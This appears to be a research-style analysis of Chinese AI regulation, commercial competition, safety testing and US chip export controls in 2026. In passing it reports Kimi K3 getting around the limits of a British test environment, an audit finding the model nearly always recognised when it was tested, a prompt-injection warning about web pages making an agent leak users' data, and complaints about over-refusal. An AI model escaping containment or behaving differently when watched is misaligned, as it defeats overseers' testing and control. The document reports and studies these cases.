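Control over releases is older and stricter. The government's Interim Measures for generative AI, which took effect on 15 August 2023, require most chatbots offered to the Chinese public to pass a safety assessment and register with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator. The process works roughly as follows:

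1. The developer tests its model, or pays an outside assessor to do so.
2. It sends the results to the CAC's provincial office, along with an account of its training data, its list of blocked keywords and its test questions.
3. Provincial officials check the documents, put their own questions to the model and ask for changes if they are dissatisfied.
4. The provincial office passes the application to the CAC in Beijing, which makes the final decision.
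5. The developer receives a registration number, displays it in the product and opens the service to the public.

An app that only connects to a registered model can use a shorter local procedure. Updates to a registered model are less clear-cut, because a small improvement and a new system can have nearly the same name.

A technical standard from 2024 lists 31 risks that developers must test for, starting with political content that violates "core socialist values", followed by discrimination, commercial wrongdoing, violations of people's rights and unreliable answers in specialised fields. A developer must have at least 2,000 test questions and use at least 1,000 of them, and at least 90 per cent of the answers must be acceptable.

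The standard also requires at least 500 questions that the model should refuse, and the model must refuse at least 95 per cent of those the developer tries. It requires at least another 500 that the model should answer, and the model may refuse no more than 5 per cent of those tried. Without that limit, a developer could pass by making its chatbot refuse to discuss Chinese history or politics at all. The required questions are about content, so a model could pass them all and still be very good at breaking into computer networks.

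The rules set no firm deadline for a decision, and applicants have usually waited months. The delay to a launch can be shorter than the wait, because a company can apply with a nearly finished model and keep improving it while it waits.

Publishing weights does not by itself require registration, because the Interim Measures apply to services for the public in mainland China and exempt research and development that provides no such service. If Moonshot put a new model on Hugging Face but ran no service with it, the rules would not apply. A company in Shanghai that built a public chatbot on the model would have to register, but a company in Berlin would not. The state therefore has the least control over open-weight releases, which developers cannot take back.

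### Has approval slowed anybody down?

The clearest case is Baidu's chatbot Ernie Bot. Baidu presented it on 16 March 2023, but most people in China could not use it freely until 31 August, two weeks after the Interim Measures took effect. Part of the delay was unusual, because Baidu was waiting for the government to finish writing the rules, and the company may also have needed the time to improve its product.

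The delay hurt Baidu less than it might have because other companies, including Zhipu and Baichuan, opened their chatbots at about the same time. A rule that delays every developer gives none of them a reason to cheat on its own testing, as long as foreign chatbots are unavailable. This is the only time the Chinese government has come close to slowing the whole domestic race, and it did so mainly to control political content.

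No comparable delay to a leading model has come to light since. Moonshot could hardly have released models so often if each new version had waited several months for approval after it was ready. The approval system has not kept the number of models down either. *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (Thorbecke, 2026) cites a Bloomberg Intelligence count of nearly 1,000 large language models in China.

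Registration probably discourages small companies more than large ones. ByteDance has many employees who know how to deal with censors, and it can spread their salaries over hundreds of millions of users. A start-up has to pay for the same keyword lists and test questions before it has any users. In this way, content control slightly reduces the number of competitors without slowing the leaders.

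### Officials begin to worry about loss of control

Chinese regulators have also begun to write about AI that escapes human control. A safety framework issued under the CAC's guidance in September 2024 did not rule out future systems copying themselves and seeking power. The 2025 version added the possibility of a sudden leap in intelligence and made preventing loss of control a principle, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026). These frameworks are guidance and do not stop companies from releasing anything.

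In May 2026, the CAC and other agencies issued more specific guidelines on AI agents. Under the guidelines, developers should improve their ability to detect, block and recover from an agent's improper behaviour, and users should have the final say over its decisions. The first prominent test of Chinese officials' concern came three months later, when Moonshot's Kimi K3 got around the limits of a British government test environment. No Chinese regulator is known to have restricted K3 as a result, and Moonshot published K3.1 Pro in November.

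China still has no national AI law, as Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026) noted after an NDRC briefing on 3 November. At the briefing, the agency repeated its July promise to move faster on a comprehensive one. AiSeek's *China prepares AI safety rules spanning development to deployment* (2026) reports that the law would cover data, computing power, algorithms and important uses of AI. The NDRC also plans safety standards for every stage from development to use, but the reports give no timetable. Standards for development could matter a great deal because they might apply before a company publishes a model's weights, when the present system mostly does not apply.

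Two weeks later *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theoretical journal, published *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* (2026) under the name Qing Yuan. The essay said that the most advanced models already showed signs of escaping human constraints, and that during an "intelligence explosion" AI might develop goals that differed from what people expected and even threaten human survival. *Qiushi*'s website repeated the passage on 27 November, so it was unlikely to have been a mistake. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called it the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet, according to jacquesthibs.

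The essay's proposals are much milder than its warning. Qing Yuan wants laws, technical monitoring, early warnings, emergency plans and red lines, but also wants governments to leave industry reasonable room to experiment, and never suggests that developers should slow down. In July, after OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口“锅”？* (2026), a commentary on the same website, had taken a similar position. It argued that the answer was to govern AI faster, not to refuse to develop it, and criticised European regulation for holding back innovation.

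A developer preparing a release in December 2026 needed much the same approval as in 2024, although officials' language had become stricter. Singer and Sheehan's theory that Beijing tightens control when it feels technologically strong would predict stricter rules as well, as Chinese models approach American ones. For developers, the pressure to keep up with competitors far outweighed the regulatory reasons to delay.

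## What the competition does to safety testing

Developers run safety tests after finishing a model and before selling it, when delays lose them the most revenue. Suppose a new model stays ahead of its competitors for ten weeks. If its developer spends two of those weeks on safety tests, it loses a fifth of the period in which it can charge the most. If every developer tested for two weeks, none would lose any of its lead, but each could still gain by skipping the tests while the others did them.

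Customers seldom reward a developer for delaying a release to test its safety, because they can't see what the tests found. CTC Sentinel (2026), a counterterrorism journal published at West Point, notes that public leaderboards rank a new model's abilities within hours of its release. Developers measure safety privately, against their own standards, and don't have to publish the results. Even a customer who saw them might not pay for a safer model, since the victims of a cyberattack carried out with it would usually be other people.

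Safeguards can also make a model look worse. When Anthropic's Fable 5 detects a risky request, it may refuse or pass the task to a less capable model. Moonshot AI disclosed on its page for Kimi K3 that this happened on 14 of the 80 tasks in its own programming test, which includes some cybersecurity work. It also happened on at least 35 per cent of tasks in another programming test, SWE-Marathon, where Fable scored 35 and K3 scored 42. Moonshot acknowledged that this may have lowered Fable's score. After Zhipu added safeguards to GLM-5.3 in August 2026, a Hugging Face user praised the model but complained, in a post called *More refusals than 5.2*, that it refused requests just as Claude does.

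Safeguards offer little protection once a developer has published a model's weights. Research from May 2026 showed that people can remove safeguards from open-weight models quickly and easily, according to Lawfare. The developer also can't recall the weights, so its most important tests are the ones it runs before releasing them.

Waiting at that stage need not cost the developer much money, because it can sell access to the model in the meantime. Moonshot AI sold access to K3 for eleven days while it held back the weights. In its launch post, it said it was working out technical details with the companies that would host the model. But it also promised to release the weights by 27 July. It made that promise before any outside tester had published results, which left it little room to react to a bad one.

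### What the developers report

*DeepSeek-V4* (2026), DeepSeek's report on its April model, has sections on Chinese writing, search, office work and programming, but none on safety. Moonshot's page for K3 lists 45 benchmarks. None tests for deception, loss of control or help with biological weapons, and cybersecurity appears only within the company's own programming test. *GLM-5*, Zhipu's report on a predecessor of GLM-5.2, covers reasoning, programming, agents and five everyday uses.

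Alibaba has disclosed a little more. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a non-profit's twice-yearly assessment, credits Alibaba with being more open than its peers about misalignment, a model's tendency to behave in ways its developer did not intend. But the institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June, two months before Alibaba released Qwen3.8-Max.

Outsiders have filled some of the gaps. Two government bodies that test models, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), published scores for K3 and GLM-5.2 in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

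| Model | What the developer reports | What outsiders found | Sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 | Knowledge, reasoning, programming, search and office work, with no section on safety | F for the company's risk assessment | *DeepSeek-V4*, Future of Life Institute |
| Kimi K3 | 45 benchmarks, none on biological weapons, deception or loss of control | 32% on a test of building cyberattacks, which its safeguards did not block | Moonshot AI, UK AISI and CAISI |
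| Qwen3.8-Max | Some results on misalignment, for earlier Qwen models | F for the company's risk assessment, before this model | Future of Life Institute |
| GLM-5.2 | Reasoning, programming, agents and everyday uses, for GLM-5 | 24% on the same test of building cyberattacks; F for the company's risk assessment, before this model | *GLM-5*, UK AISI and CAISI, Future of Life Institute |

The institute graded nine companies on risk assessment, which covers tests for dangerous abilities, outside testing before release, and rewards for people who report flaws. All three Chinese companies in the index failed. The index did not include Moonshot or ByteDance.

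Seven specialists graded the companies on 37 indicators, using public documents and a survey. The table compares the three Chinese companies with Anthropic, which came first, and with the two other companies that failed overall, Elon Musk's xAI and the French developer Mistral. The score is the average that determines the overall grade, out of a maximum of 4.3.

| | Anthropic | Zhipu | Alibaba | xAI | DeepSeek | Mistral |
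|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall | C+ | D- | D- | F | F | F |
| Score | 2.66 | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.65 | 0.47 | 0.33 |
| Risk assessment | C+ | F | F | D- | F | F |
| Current harms | B- | C- | C- | F | D- | F |
| Safety frameworks | B- | D- | D- | D | F | F |
| Existential safety | D+ | F | F | F | F | F |
| Governance | B | F | D- | F | F | F |
| Information sharing | B+ | D | D | D | D- | D- |

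A company that tests carefully but publishes little could get a worse grade than it deserves. Zhipu answered the survey, while Alibaba and DeepSeek did not, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). Answering doesn't seem to have helped Zhipu much, since its score was only 0.01 higher than Alibaba's. The Future of Life Institute believes competition may reward profits over safety, so it hopes that publishing the grades will embarrass companies into doing better. So far this has had little effect in China. DeepSeek fell from D to F between the last two editions, and Zhipu from D to D-.

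### What outside testers found

UK AISI and CAISI gave K3 two kinds of cyber test. The first, ExploitBench, uses 41 recent flaws in the software Chrome uses to run web pages' code. A model scores points for each stage it reaches in turning a flaw into a working attack. K3 scored 32 per cent and GLM-5.2 scored 24. K3 never reached the final stage, in which an attacker can run any program on the victim's computer. The most capable American models reached it for an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

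In the second test, the model attacks a simulated company network of about 20 machines. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. On average, K3 reached step 17, GLM-5.2 reached step 11 and the best American models reached step 28.5. K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, compared with six and seven for the two best models.

K3 succeeded in one of ten attempts, but an attacker can keep trying. If each attempt has a 10 per cent chance of success, seven attempts give a 52 per cent chance of at least one success (1 − 0.9⁷). Real attackers have a harder job, because the test network had no defenders, did not penalise actions that would set off alarms and contained a deliberate way in. Ten attempts are also too few to estimate K3's success rate precisely.

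The testers switched off the American models' safeguards to measure their full ability. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks, so a customer could have used it as the testers did. The security company Irregular tested a copy of K3 that it ran itself and reported in *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* that the model was particularly good at turning partial access to a system into a complete attack.

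Neither of these assessments measured how K3 behaves when nobody asks it to attack anything. In August, K3 got around the limits of a British government test environment. Asharq Al-Awsat's *Chinese Startup Moonshot's AI Model Breaks Out of Testing Environment, Researchers Say* reports that the researchers expected other models with similar access to find the same shortcut. Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic had recently disclosed comparable incidents, so the escape is poor evidence that Chinese developers in particular test too little. A small private audit by Anzen Research found that K3 nearly always recognised when it was being tested. If so, its good behaviour in tests may not carry over to ordinary use.

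Concordia AI, a safety organisation in Beijing, tracks risks more systematically. Its monitoring platform covers 15 developers worldwide, including DeepSeek, OpenAI and Anthropic, and four kinds of risk: cyberattacks, biological risks, chemical risks and loss of control, according to *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring*. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* (2026) reported in May that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control had stalled. By August the platform's risk indices had risen severalfold, and several models had crossed what Concordia considers a key threshold. These industry-wide trends do not show that Chinese models are getting worse relative to American ones.

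The state research institute CAICT has tested programming models itself and found that most lacked sufficient safeguards against use in cyberattacks, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24*. CAICT invited companies to register for its 2026 assessments, according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*. A developer that expects a poor result can therefore probably choose not to take part.

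### Promises, and one delay

In December 2024 a group of Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, signed safety commitments coordinated by CAICT. Singer (2025) pointed out in *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* that these resembled Western companies' earlier promises. The companies renewed the commitments in July 2025 with slightly more emphasis on frontier risks, but DeepSeek did not take part, according to AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*.

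Some Chinese developers had also signed international commitments at a summit in Seoul in 2024. AI Frontiers found that none of these developers had fulfilled them, although compliance was patchy in other countries too. By June 2026, Zhipu, Alibaba and DeepSeek still had not published a safety framework, a document that sets out which dangers a company tests for and what it will do if it finds them.

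Shanghai AI Laboratory did publish a framework for managing frontier risks, written with Concordia AI and released in July 2025 along with results from the laboratory's own risk tests. The laboratory is state-backed rather than commercial and does not depend on selling models, so a competitor's release harms it much less than it would harm Moonshot.

Zhipu took the clearest voluntary safety step by a competing company. Axios' *A chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that on 14 August 2026 Zhipu warned that GLM-5.3 was very good at finding and exploiting security flaws, and said it would therefore withhold the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened its safeguards. Zhipu also restricted the most sensitive features to selected security partners. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI knew of no earlier case in which a Chinese laboratory had publicly given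 safety as its reason for delaying weights, according to eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*.

Zhipu said in its description of GLM-5.3 that the model's cyber skills had developed faster than expected. But Axios reported that the company had deliberately trained the model on cyber tasks, so Zhipu can have been surprised only by how quickly the skills developed.

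The two-week delay helped defenders somewhat. Zhipu published a list of 2,436 flaws it had found in 269 open-source projects, including parts of the Linux operating system. If the projects' maintainers had only those two weeks, they would have needed to fix about 174 flaws a day.

Zhipu then released the weights under a licence with almost no restrictions. But OpenAI and Anthropic make organisations register before using the models that are best at exploiting flaws, as *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* explains. Zhipu's precaution also put it at little disadvantage, since it held the weights back only three days longer than Moonshot had held back K3's for technical reasons.

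Other companies have taken smaller steps. Concordia AI reported in October that Moonshot was curbing the use of Kimi for cyberattacks. ByteDance has set up a department for AI data and safety at the same level as its model team, according to TechNode's *ByteDance reportedly forms new AI data and safety department* (2026). The department's reported duties are mainly to find, generate, clean and check training data, so it may do less for safety than its name suggests.

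### Evidence of misuse

In November 2026 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported a marked rise since September in attacks by people using AI agents, according to CyberScoop. The attackers combined automated tools with cheap open models or with illegally resold access to other models. AI made the attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent, though the methods were not new. The centre thought good security practice would have prevented nearly all of them.

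Some of these attackers probably used Chinese models, because most of the strong, cheap open models are Chinese. The rise also began soon after Moonshot and Zhipu published the weights of K3 and GLM-5.3. But tools for running AI agents were improving over the same months, and any attackers who used resold access may well have been using closed American models. The finding is good evidence that cheap open models help attackers, but it cannot show how much of the harm comes from Chinese ones.

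Better testing might not have prevented it either. Moonshot released K3's weights four days after UK AISI and CAISI published the model's cyber scores. Attackers who use old methods need a cheap model that does as they ask, and price competition supplies such models even if every developer knows exactly what its models can do.

### Whether competition is to blame

DeepSeek's record suggests that commercial pressure is not the main reason for weak testing. Of the three graded Chinese companies, it should have felt the least commercial pressure, because Liang Wenfeng, who controls it, does not treat revenue as a priority and let competitors release their models first in early 2026. Yet DeepSeek got the lowest grade of the three, and its report on V4 has no section on safety. The company was still competing on capability, which may create pressure of its own, but it had quiet months in which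 it could have tested V4 for dangers and published the results.

Developers can also get poor grades without being in China's crowded market. xAI and Mistral did worse than Zhipu and Alibaba. Anthropic came first even though it faces strong competition too.

Alibaba has far more people and money than Zhipu but scored almost the same, so small staffs are not a good explanation. A shortage of computing power is more plausible. *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026) includes safety among the areas in which Chinese developers have to work around limited computing. But some tests need very little computing. Ten attempts at the simulated company network, each limited to 100 million tokens, would cost at most $15,000 at K3's output price of $15 per million tokens. Building such a network and hiring people to run the tests would cost more, but still far less than training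 a model.

Official priorities explain more about the companies' grades. Zhipu and Alibaba got their best grades for current harms, which include privacy, watermarking and performance on standard safety benchmarks, but failed risk assessment. xAI did better on risk assessment than on current harms. We would expect this pattern if Chinese companies concentrate on what their regulators check. The institute similarly wrote that the Chinese companies' ratings mostly reflect their country's regulations, and it called leaving existential safety entirely to government guidance "complete passivity".

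Safety also has a broader and more political meaning for Chinese officials than it does in the West. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) argues that the Communist Party's political goals remain central to it. Lingua Sinica's *China Chatbot 26* says that agreement with the Party's definitions is a substantial part of the official tests. Officials also pay attention to other dangers. In March 2026 the national cybersecurity emergency team warned that hidden instructions on web pages could make OpenClaw, a popular AI agent, leak its users' data, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26*. The Ministry of State Security then issued its own warning, the "Safe Lobster Farming Manual". But both warnings were addressed to users, and neither required developers to test anything.

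Competition has not stopped companies from obeying the rules that the government does impose. In the summer of 2026, Alibaba took agent features in its Qwen app offline until it could work out how to comply with new rules on human-like AI. ByteDance did the same with Doubao about a week later, according to Trivium China's *ByteDance joins Ali in pulling AI agents offline* (2026). The two companies had spent heavily to win the same users, yet each withdrew part of its product, which was easier to do because the rules applied to both.

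Chinese developers may also test little because they don't think their models are dangerous yet. Concordia AI reported, for example, that CAICT gave loss of control a medium-to-low priority because it thought the danger unlikely in the near term. Zhipu's behaviour fits this explanation well. It had not publicly cited safety as a reason to delay earlier models, but it held back GLM-5.3 when the model's cyber skills jumped, during one of the busiest periods for Chinese releases.

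A research culture with little concern for catastrophic risk is harder to rule out. Shanghai AI Laboratory's work at least shows that Chinese researchers have the skill to test for such risk and that some want to.

Competition probably does more to weaken companies' existing precautions than to stop companies from adopting precautions in the first place. The Future of Life Institute reports that in the United States, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped promises to pause development if their models approach dangerous limits, and that some cited what their competitors might do. Chinese companies had made few such promises, so they had less to give up.

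### Whether being behind makes them safer

A reasonable counterargument is that if Chinese models are months behind American ones, the world has already had time to prepare for whatever they can do. A company that skips tests on such a model takes less risk than one at the frontier, because others have already tested and used stronger models. DeepSeek estimated that V4 trailed the leading models by three to six months in reasoning, and Lawfare reported that UK AISI put the lag of leading open-weight models at four to seven months.

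The July tests support this up to a point, since K3 did much worse than the best American models. Chinese officials may have reasoned similarly. Tech Policy Press's *Will China Crack Down on Open Weight Models* infers from their inaction that they did not see the open release of V4, GLM-5.2 or K3 as an unacceptable risk.

Even if an open model lags behind in ability, it may be the most capable one that a criminal can use freely, because American developers put safeguards on the public versions of their strongest models and restrict some of them to registered customers. An evaluation of GLM-5.2 found it only a few months behind the leaders in ability but far behind in safety, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*.

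The argument also weakened within weeks of K3's release. GLM-5.3 achieved the best result on CyberGym, a test of finding security flaws, and more than doubled GLM-5.2's results on exploiting them. If those exploitation results include ExploitBench, GLM-5.3 would have scored above 48 per cent there, well ahead of K3's 32. Defenders also get little time. According to the British institute, a model first completed its simulated company network in April 2026, and K3 did so in July. In June the heads of cybersecurity in the Five Eyes intelligence alliance warned that AI was only months away from dramatically accelerating cyber threats, according to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026).

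The lag offers no protection against some dangers. A company that lets K3 operate its computers needs to know whether K3 will stay within its limits, and it cannot learn that from the existence of a stronger American model.

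## What would change if pressure from the United States eased

How far Chinese developers trail American ones depends partly on how many advanced chips they can use, and the American government has a good deal of control over that. Better relations between the two countries would probably lead to looser chip controls, which would speed Chinese developers up, though better relations might also slow some of them by weakening their wish to beat America.

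The table lists the most likely effect of each change. The last row covers a fall in the number of Chinese developers, which could happen regardless of US policy.

| Change | Price competition | Release competition | Capability race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese developers can use more American chips | Stronger | Faster | Faster |
| Founders and officials care less about beating America | Little change | Little change | Somewhat slower |
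| American developers stop improving their models | Little change | Little change at first | Slower once Chinese models draw level |
| Only three or four Chinese developers remain | Weaker | Slower | Possibly faster |

### How far behind they are

Kimi K3 arrived in July 2026, sooner than many Americans had expected. According to Fortune (2026), Dario Amodei had thought that no Chinese model would get so close to the best American ones for another six months, and Elon Musk had suggested early 2027. In August an updated DeepSeek V4-Pro scored 53 on an Artificial Analysis index, while OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 61 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 63. IT之家's *70天超10款模型* (2026) also reports that V4-Pro cost an average of $0.06 per task, compared with $2.34 for Opus 5.

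The longest and shortest estimates of the gap both come from DeepSeek. Liang Wenfeng gave several estimates in the leaked investor meeting of May 2026, long extracts of which appear in 凤凰网科技's *梁文锋3万字融资会议实录（金句版）* (2026). In October, DeepSeek's researchers estimated a much shorter gap, according to The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026).

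| Estimated lag | What it compares | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 3–6 months | DeepSeek V4 and the leading models, in reasoning | *DeepSeek-V4* |
| 3–6 months, or 9 without distillation | DeepSeek and the American frontier | The News International |
| 4–7 months | Leading open-weight models and the frontier | Lawfare |
| About 7 months | Chinese models and leading American releases | IEEE ComSoc |
| 6–12 months, 12–18 months or two years | China and the United States, according to Liang | 凤凰网科技 |

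The shorter estimates mostly compare how well published models do on tests. Liang was probably also considering model size and computing power. Liang told investors that the largest models use about 800 billion parameters for each token, compared with tens of billions in Chinese models. Training a model that size would take 50,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips or 200,000 of Huawei's 950 chips, and research would need more. DeepSeek had the equivalent of about 20,000 of Nvidia's older H-series chips, most of which had arrived in the previous month or two.

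### What more chips would do

Liang summed up the position as being two years behind America with a twentieth of its computing power. Those two figures allow a rough estimate of how much more chips would help. Suppose that better methods cut the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability by a factor *r* each year. A developer that gets there *L* years after the leader then needs only a fraction of the leader's computing power:

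- fraction needed = 1 / *r*^*L*
- with a twentieth of the power and a two-year lag, *r*² = 20, so *r* is about 4.5
- with a fifth of the power, *L* = ln 5 ÷ ln 4.5, or about 13 months
- with half the power, *L* = ln 2 ÷ ln 4.5, or about 6 months

On these assumptions, quadrupling DeepSeek's share of computing power would cut its lag by almost a year. DeepSeek would improve faster than American developers while the lag shrank, then return to roughly their pace. If the lag started at 18 months, a fifth of the power would cut it to about 10. Liang hoped to cut it to six or even three months with some fraction of America's computing power. That would take a large fraction or unusually good methods.

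DeepSeek lacks labelled training data as well as chips. Liang told investors that about half of its core researchers were labelling data, according to Momentum Works. American companies had started this work earlier, and Liang thought Chinese ones needed perhaps another year, regardless of money or hardware. Extra chips would therefore help less at first than the calculation suggests.

If pressure from the United States eased, DeepSeek would certainly buy Nvidia chips. Liang told investors that DeepSeek would ideally spend their money within six months, since it was better spent on Nvidia chips than left in a bank account. DeepSeek has since raised about twice as much again, so it is much more likely to run short of chips than of cash.

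More chips would probably bring back price competition too, since the shortage of computing power did much to end it. Liang also said that DeepSeek still had plenty of room to cut its prices.

### The rule of November 2026

Until November 2026, Chinese developers could rent Nvidia chips in overseas data centres without importing any. The US Commerce Department restricted this with a rule that took effect on 19 November. The department's export-control bureau described the rule as a way to stop companies from using remote access to get round existing limits (BIS, 2026).

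According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), an exporter needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go into a data centre that provides Chinese-owned companies with more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". A chip's score is roughly the number of trillions of operations it can do each second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's H100 scores about 16,000, so the limit equals about 750 H100s, less than 4 per cent of what DeepSeek had in May.

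Data centres that share work over a network count as one. A developer could still rent a few hundred chips from each of several unconnected companies, but training one large model on them would be hard because the chips must constantly exchange results. Semafor's *Chinese tech grapples with compute shortage* reports that Moonshot pieced together capacity from several cloud companies while developing K3.

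Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing power, according to people familiar with the matter cited in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). K2, K2.5 and K3 were released about six months apart. Moonshot recently cancelled a $150 million deal to use Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips in Indonesia, according to The News International.

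Zhipu had planned to release GLM-5.5, a model with about 3 trillion parameters, in November. One of The Business Times' sources said the new rule could push the release into 2027. But the model was already late, partly because American companies had got better at blocking distillation, so the delay is not clear evidence about chips.

The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future* is gloomier, but it is too early to tell whether it is right. Overseas data centres that already served Chinese customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence, so some Chinese developers may not lose access until then. Moonshot's forecast is also based on a complete loss of access, and companies may prefer to blame delays on Washington rather than on their own engineers. Meanwhile, Zhipu released GLM-5.4 four days after the rule took effect.

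Still, the forecast is specific, and it fits what Liang said about chips. If losing overseas computing would double the time between Moonshot's major models, getting it back should restore the old pace. The chip controls therefore count against the idea that American pressure speeds up Chinese developers in the capability race. The pressure may make them more determined, but it also takes away computing power they need to train models.

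### When Washington did loosen the controls

The United States has already relaxed some of its chip export controls, but Beijing stopped companies from taking full advantage. On 15 January 2026 the Commerce Department switched from presuming it would refuse export licenses for chips such as Nvidia's H200 to reviewing applications case by case, according to Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*. The Standard's *China's customs agents told Nvidia's H200 chips are not permitted, sources say* reports that the Chinese government told some technology companies it would approve purchases only in special circumstances, such as research with universities.

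The same thing had happened twice in 2025. President Trump banned and then allowed sales of the H20, a much weaker chip, but Beijing effectively blocked them from about August. In September China's internet regulator told Alibaba and others to cancel orders for the RTX Pro 6000D, which Nvidia had designed to comply with the American rules. Several companies had indicated they would buy tens of thousands of these chips, according to Bloomberg's *China Tells Companies to Stop Buying Nvidia Chip With AI Uses* (2025).

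Beijing wanted to protect its own chip industry. It may let in more Nvidia chips when domestic chips are good enough, or when the shortage becomes too damaging. Until then, Chinese developers may gain little if the United States allows Nvidia to sell more chips to China. Withdrawing the November rule would probably help them more, because chips rented abroad don't pass through Chinese customs.

Companies have also found ways around both governments' restrictions. Tom's Hardware's *China's Moonshot AI reportedly used Nvidia Blackwell chips for training Kimi K3* describes American claims that Moonshot rented time on foreign clouds and bought Blackwell systems, which the United States bars Chinese firms from buying and China blocks from import. For a company like that, looser controls would mostly make chips cheaper and their supply more predictable.

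### Efficiency and Chinese chips

Chinese developers may also have learned to do more with fewer chips because of export controls. Liang told investors that Chinese companies had a cost advantage because American companies had never needed to develop that skill. Zhipu says a new design lets GLM-5.4, with 750 billion parameters, match models with 2 trillion to 3 trillion.

But price competition, like chip scarcity, gives developers a reason to be efficient. Liang described efficiency as part of DeepSeek's purpose, because ordinary people have to pay to use the models. Developers would not forget these methods if they had more chips. Liang argued that efficient computing lets a company train a larger model with whatever hardware it has, which is as true of 200,000 chips as of 20,000. Some companies might become careless if chips were plentiful, but price competition would put them at a disadvantage.

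The controls also give Chinese chipmakers customers who might otherwise buy from Nvidia. Their profits rose by 2,850 per cent in the first half of 2026, according to Semafor. Liang thought Huawei's new system, which links many Ascend 950 chips together, could replace Nvidia's GB200 and GB300 at a somewhat higher price, but that it would take four Huawei chips to do the work of one Nvidia chip. He would also write off Huawei's chips over three years at most and Nvidia's over five. Over 15 years, a data centre would therefore use 20 Huawei chips for every three from Nvidia. Liang saw production capacity as the main limit on Chinese chips, so needing this many is a serious problem.

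Chinese chips are improving but remain well behind Nvidia's. Nvidia's B200 can move data between its memory and its processors almost twice as fast as Huawei's Ascend 910C, according to Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*. Chinese chips improved on this measure by about 24 per cent a year from 2017 to 2025. At that rate, Huawei would need just over three years to match the B200, and Nvidia would have released faster chips by then.

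CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* concluded that U.S. export controls could at best slow and disrupt Chinese efforts. That still seems right. If Washington loosened them, Huawei would probably develop its chips a little more slowly and lose some customers, but Beijing's import limits would keep it from losing many.

### What the companies say they want

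DeepSeek says it is trying to build AGI, and it has turned down business to do so. Liang told investors that its services for consumers and companies were by-products of that work. DeepSeek does not make video generators. They are "a good business", as ByteDance has found, but Liang sees no connection between them and the limits of intelligence.

Liang's plan for reaching AGI does not depend on the United States. DeepSeek has worked on models that reason step by step and is now working on agents. Next it wants to build models that keep learning as people do, which could then help develop their successors. It plans to work on robots after that. Liang described the motive as goodwill towards the world, and mentioned the United States mainly as a measure of progress, for example when hoping to overtake it in some areas.

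The most patriotic remark was Liang's statement that DeepSeek was buying Huawei's 950 chips to help Huawei build up the software and user base for them. But DeepSeek would also benefit from having a second supplier that Washington cannot cut off.

Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, went further than Liang in September 2025, when he told the company's cloud conference that AGI was only a starting point and that the ultimate goal was artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Wu's statement is weaker evidence of motive, because Alibaba sells computing power and benefits when customers expect to need much more of it. Zhipu's stated aim of pursuing AGI dates from 2019, well before the chip controls.

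Tencent, Xiaomi and Meituan compete mainly for users, or build models to improve products they already sell. They would still want to make better office assistants or phones if the United States and China were on good terms. ByteDance mostly belongs in this group, although it spends as if it also wanted to build the best model.

The companies' stated aims therefore have little to do with beating America. Founders may still care about that and keep national feelings out of their business plans, especially when they want foreign customers. But Liang was speaking to Chinese investors in a meeting that was supposed to be private, where an appeal to patriotism would have done him no harm, and he relied on other arguments.

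### What Chinese policymakers want

Kyle Chan, who studies Chinese industrial policy at the Brookings Institution, argues that Chinese policymakers want AI used widely across the economy and are not racing to build AGI. The government's "AI+" programme fits his view, since its targets are for adoption, not AGI.

If Chan is right, easing American pressure would barely change Beijing's plans, because the gains from wider use of AI don't depend on beating anyone. Easing the pressure would also remove one of the main reasons to expect the Chinese government to keep the capability race going if private investors lost interest.

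However, there is some evidence that Chinese leaders may take AGI more seriously as they see models improve. The NDRC praised DeepSeek and Moonshot in July 2026 for publishing trillion-parameter models. *Qiushi* published an essay in November about an intelligence explosion, though it treated the explosion as a danger to manage rather than a goal to reach first. Chan's argument is also about officials, so it can't be used to predict how DeepSeek will behave. Liang can pursue AGI under a government that mostly wants better factories, as long as investors keep funding the work.

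### The American call for a slowdown

American developers came closest to announcing a slowdown in September 2026. On the 12th, Amodei published an essay arguing that leading AI companies had to improve their models more slowly. Musk agreed within hours, and OpenAI's Sam Altman said his company would take similar steps, according to Global Times' *How US AI executives' calls for a safety slowdown* (2026).

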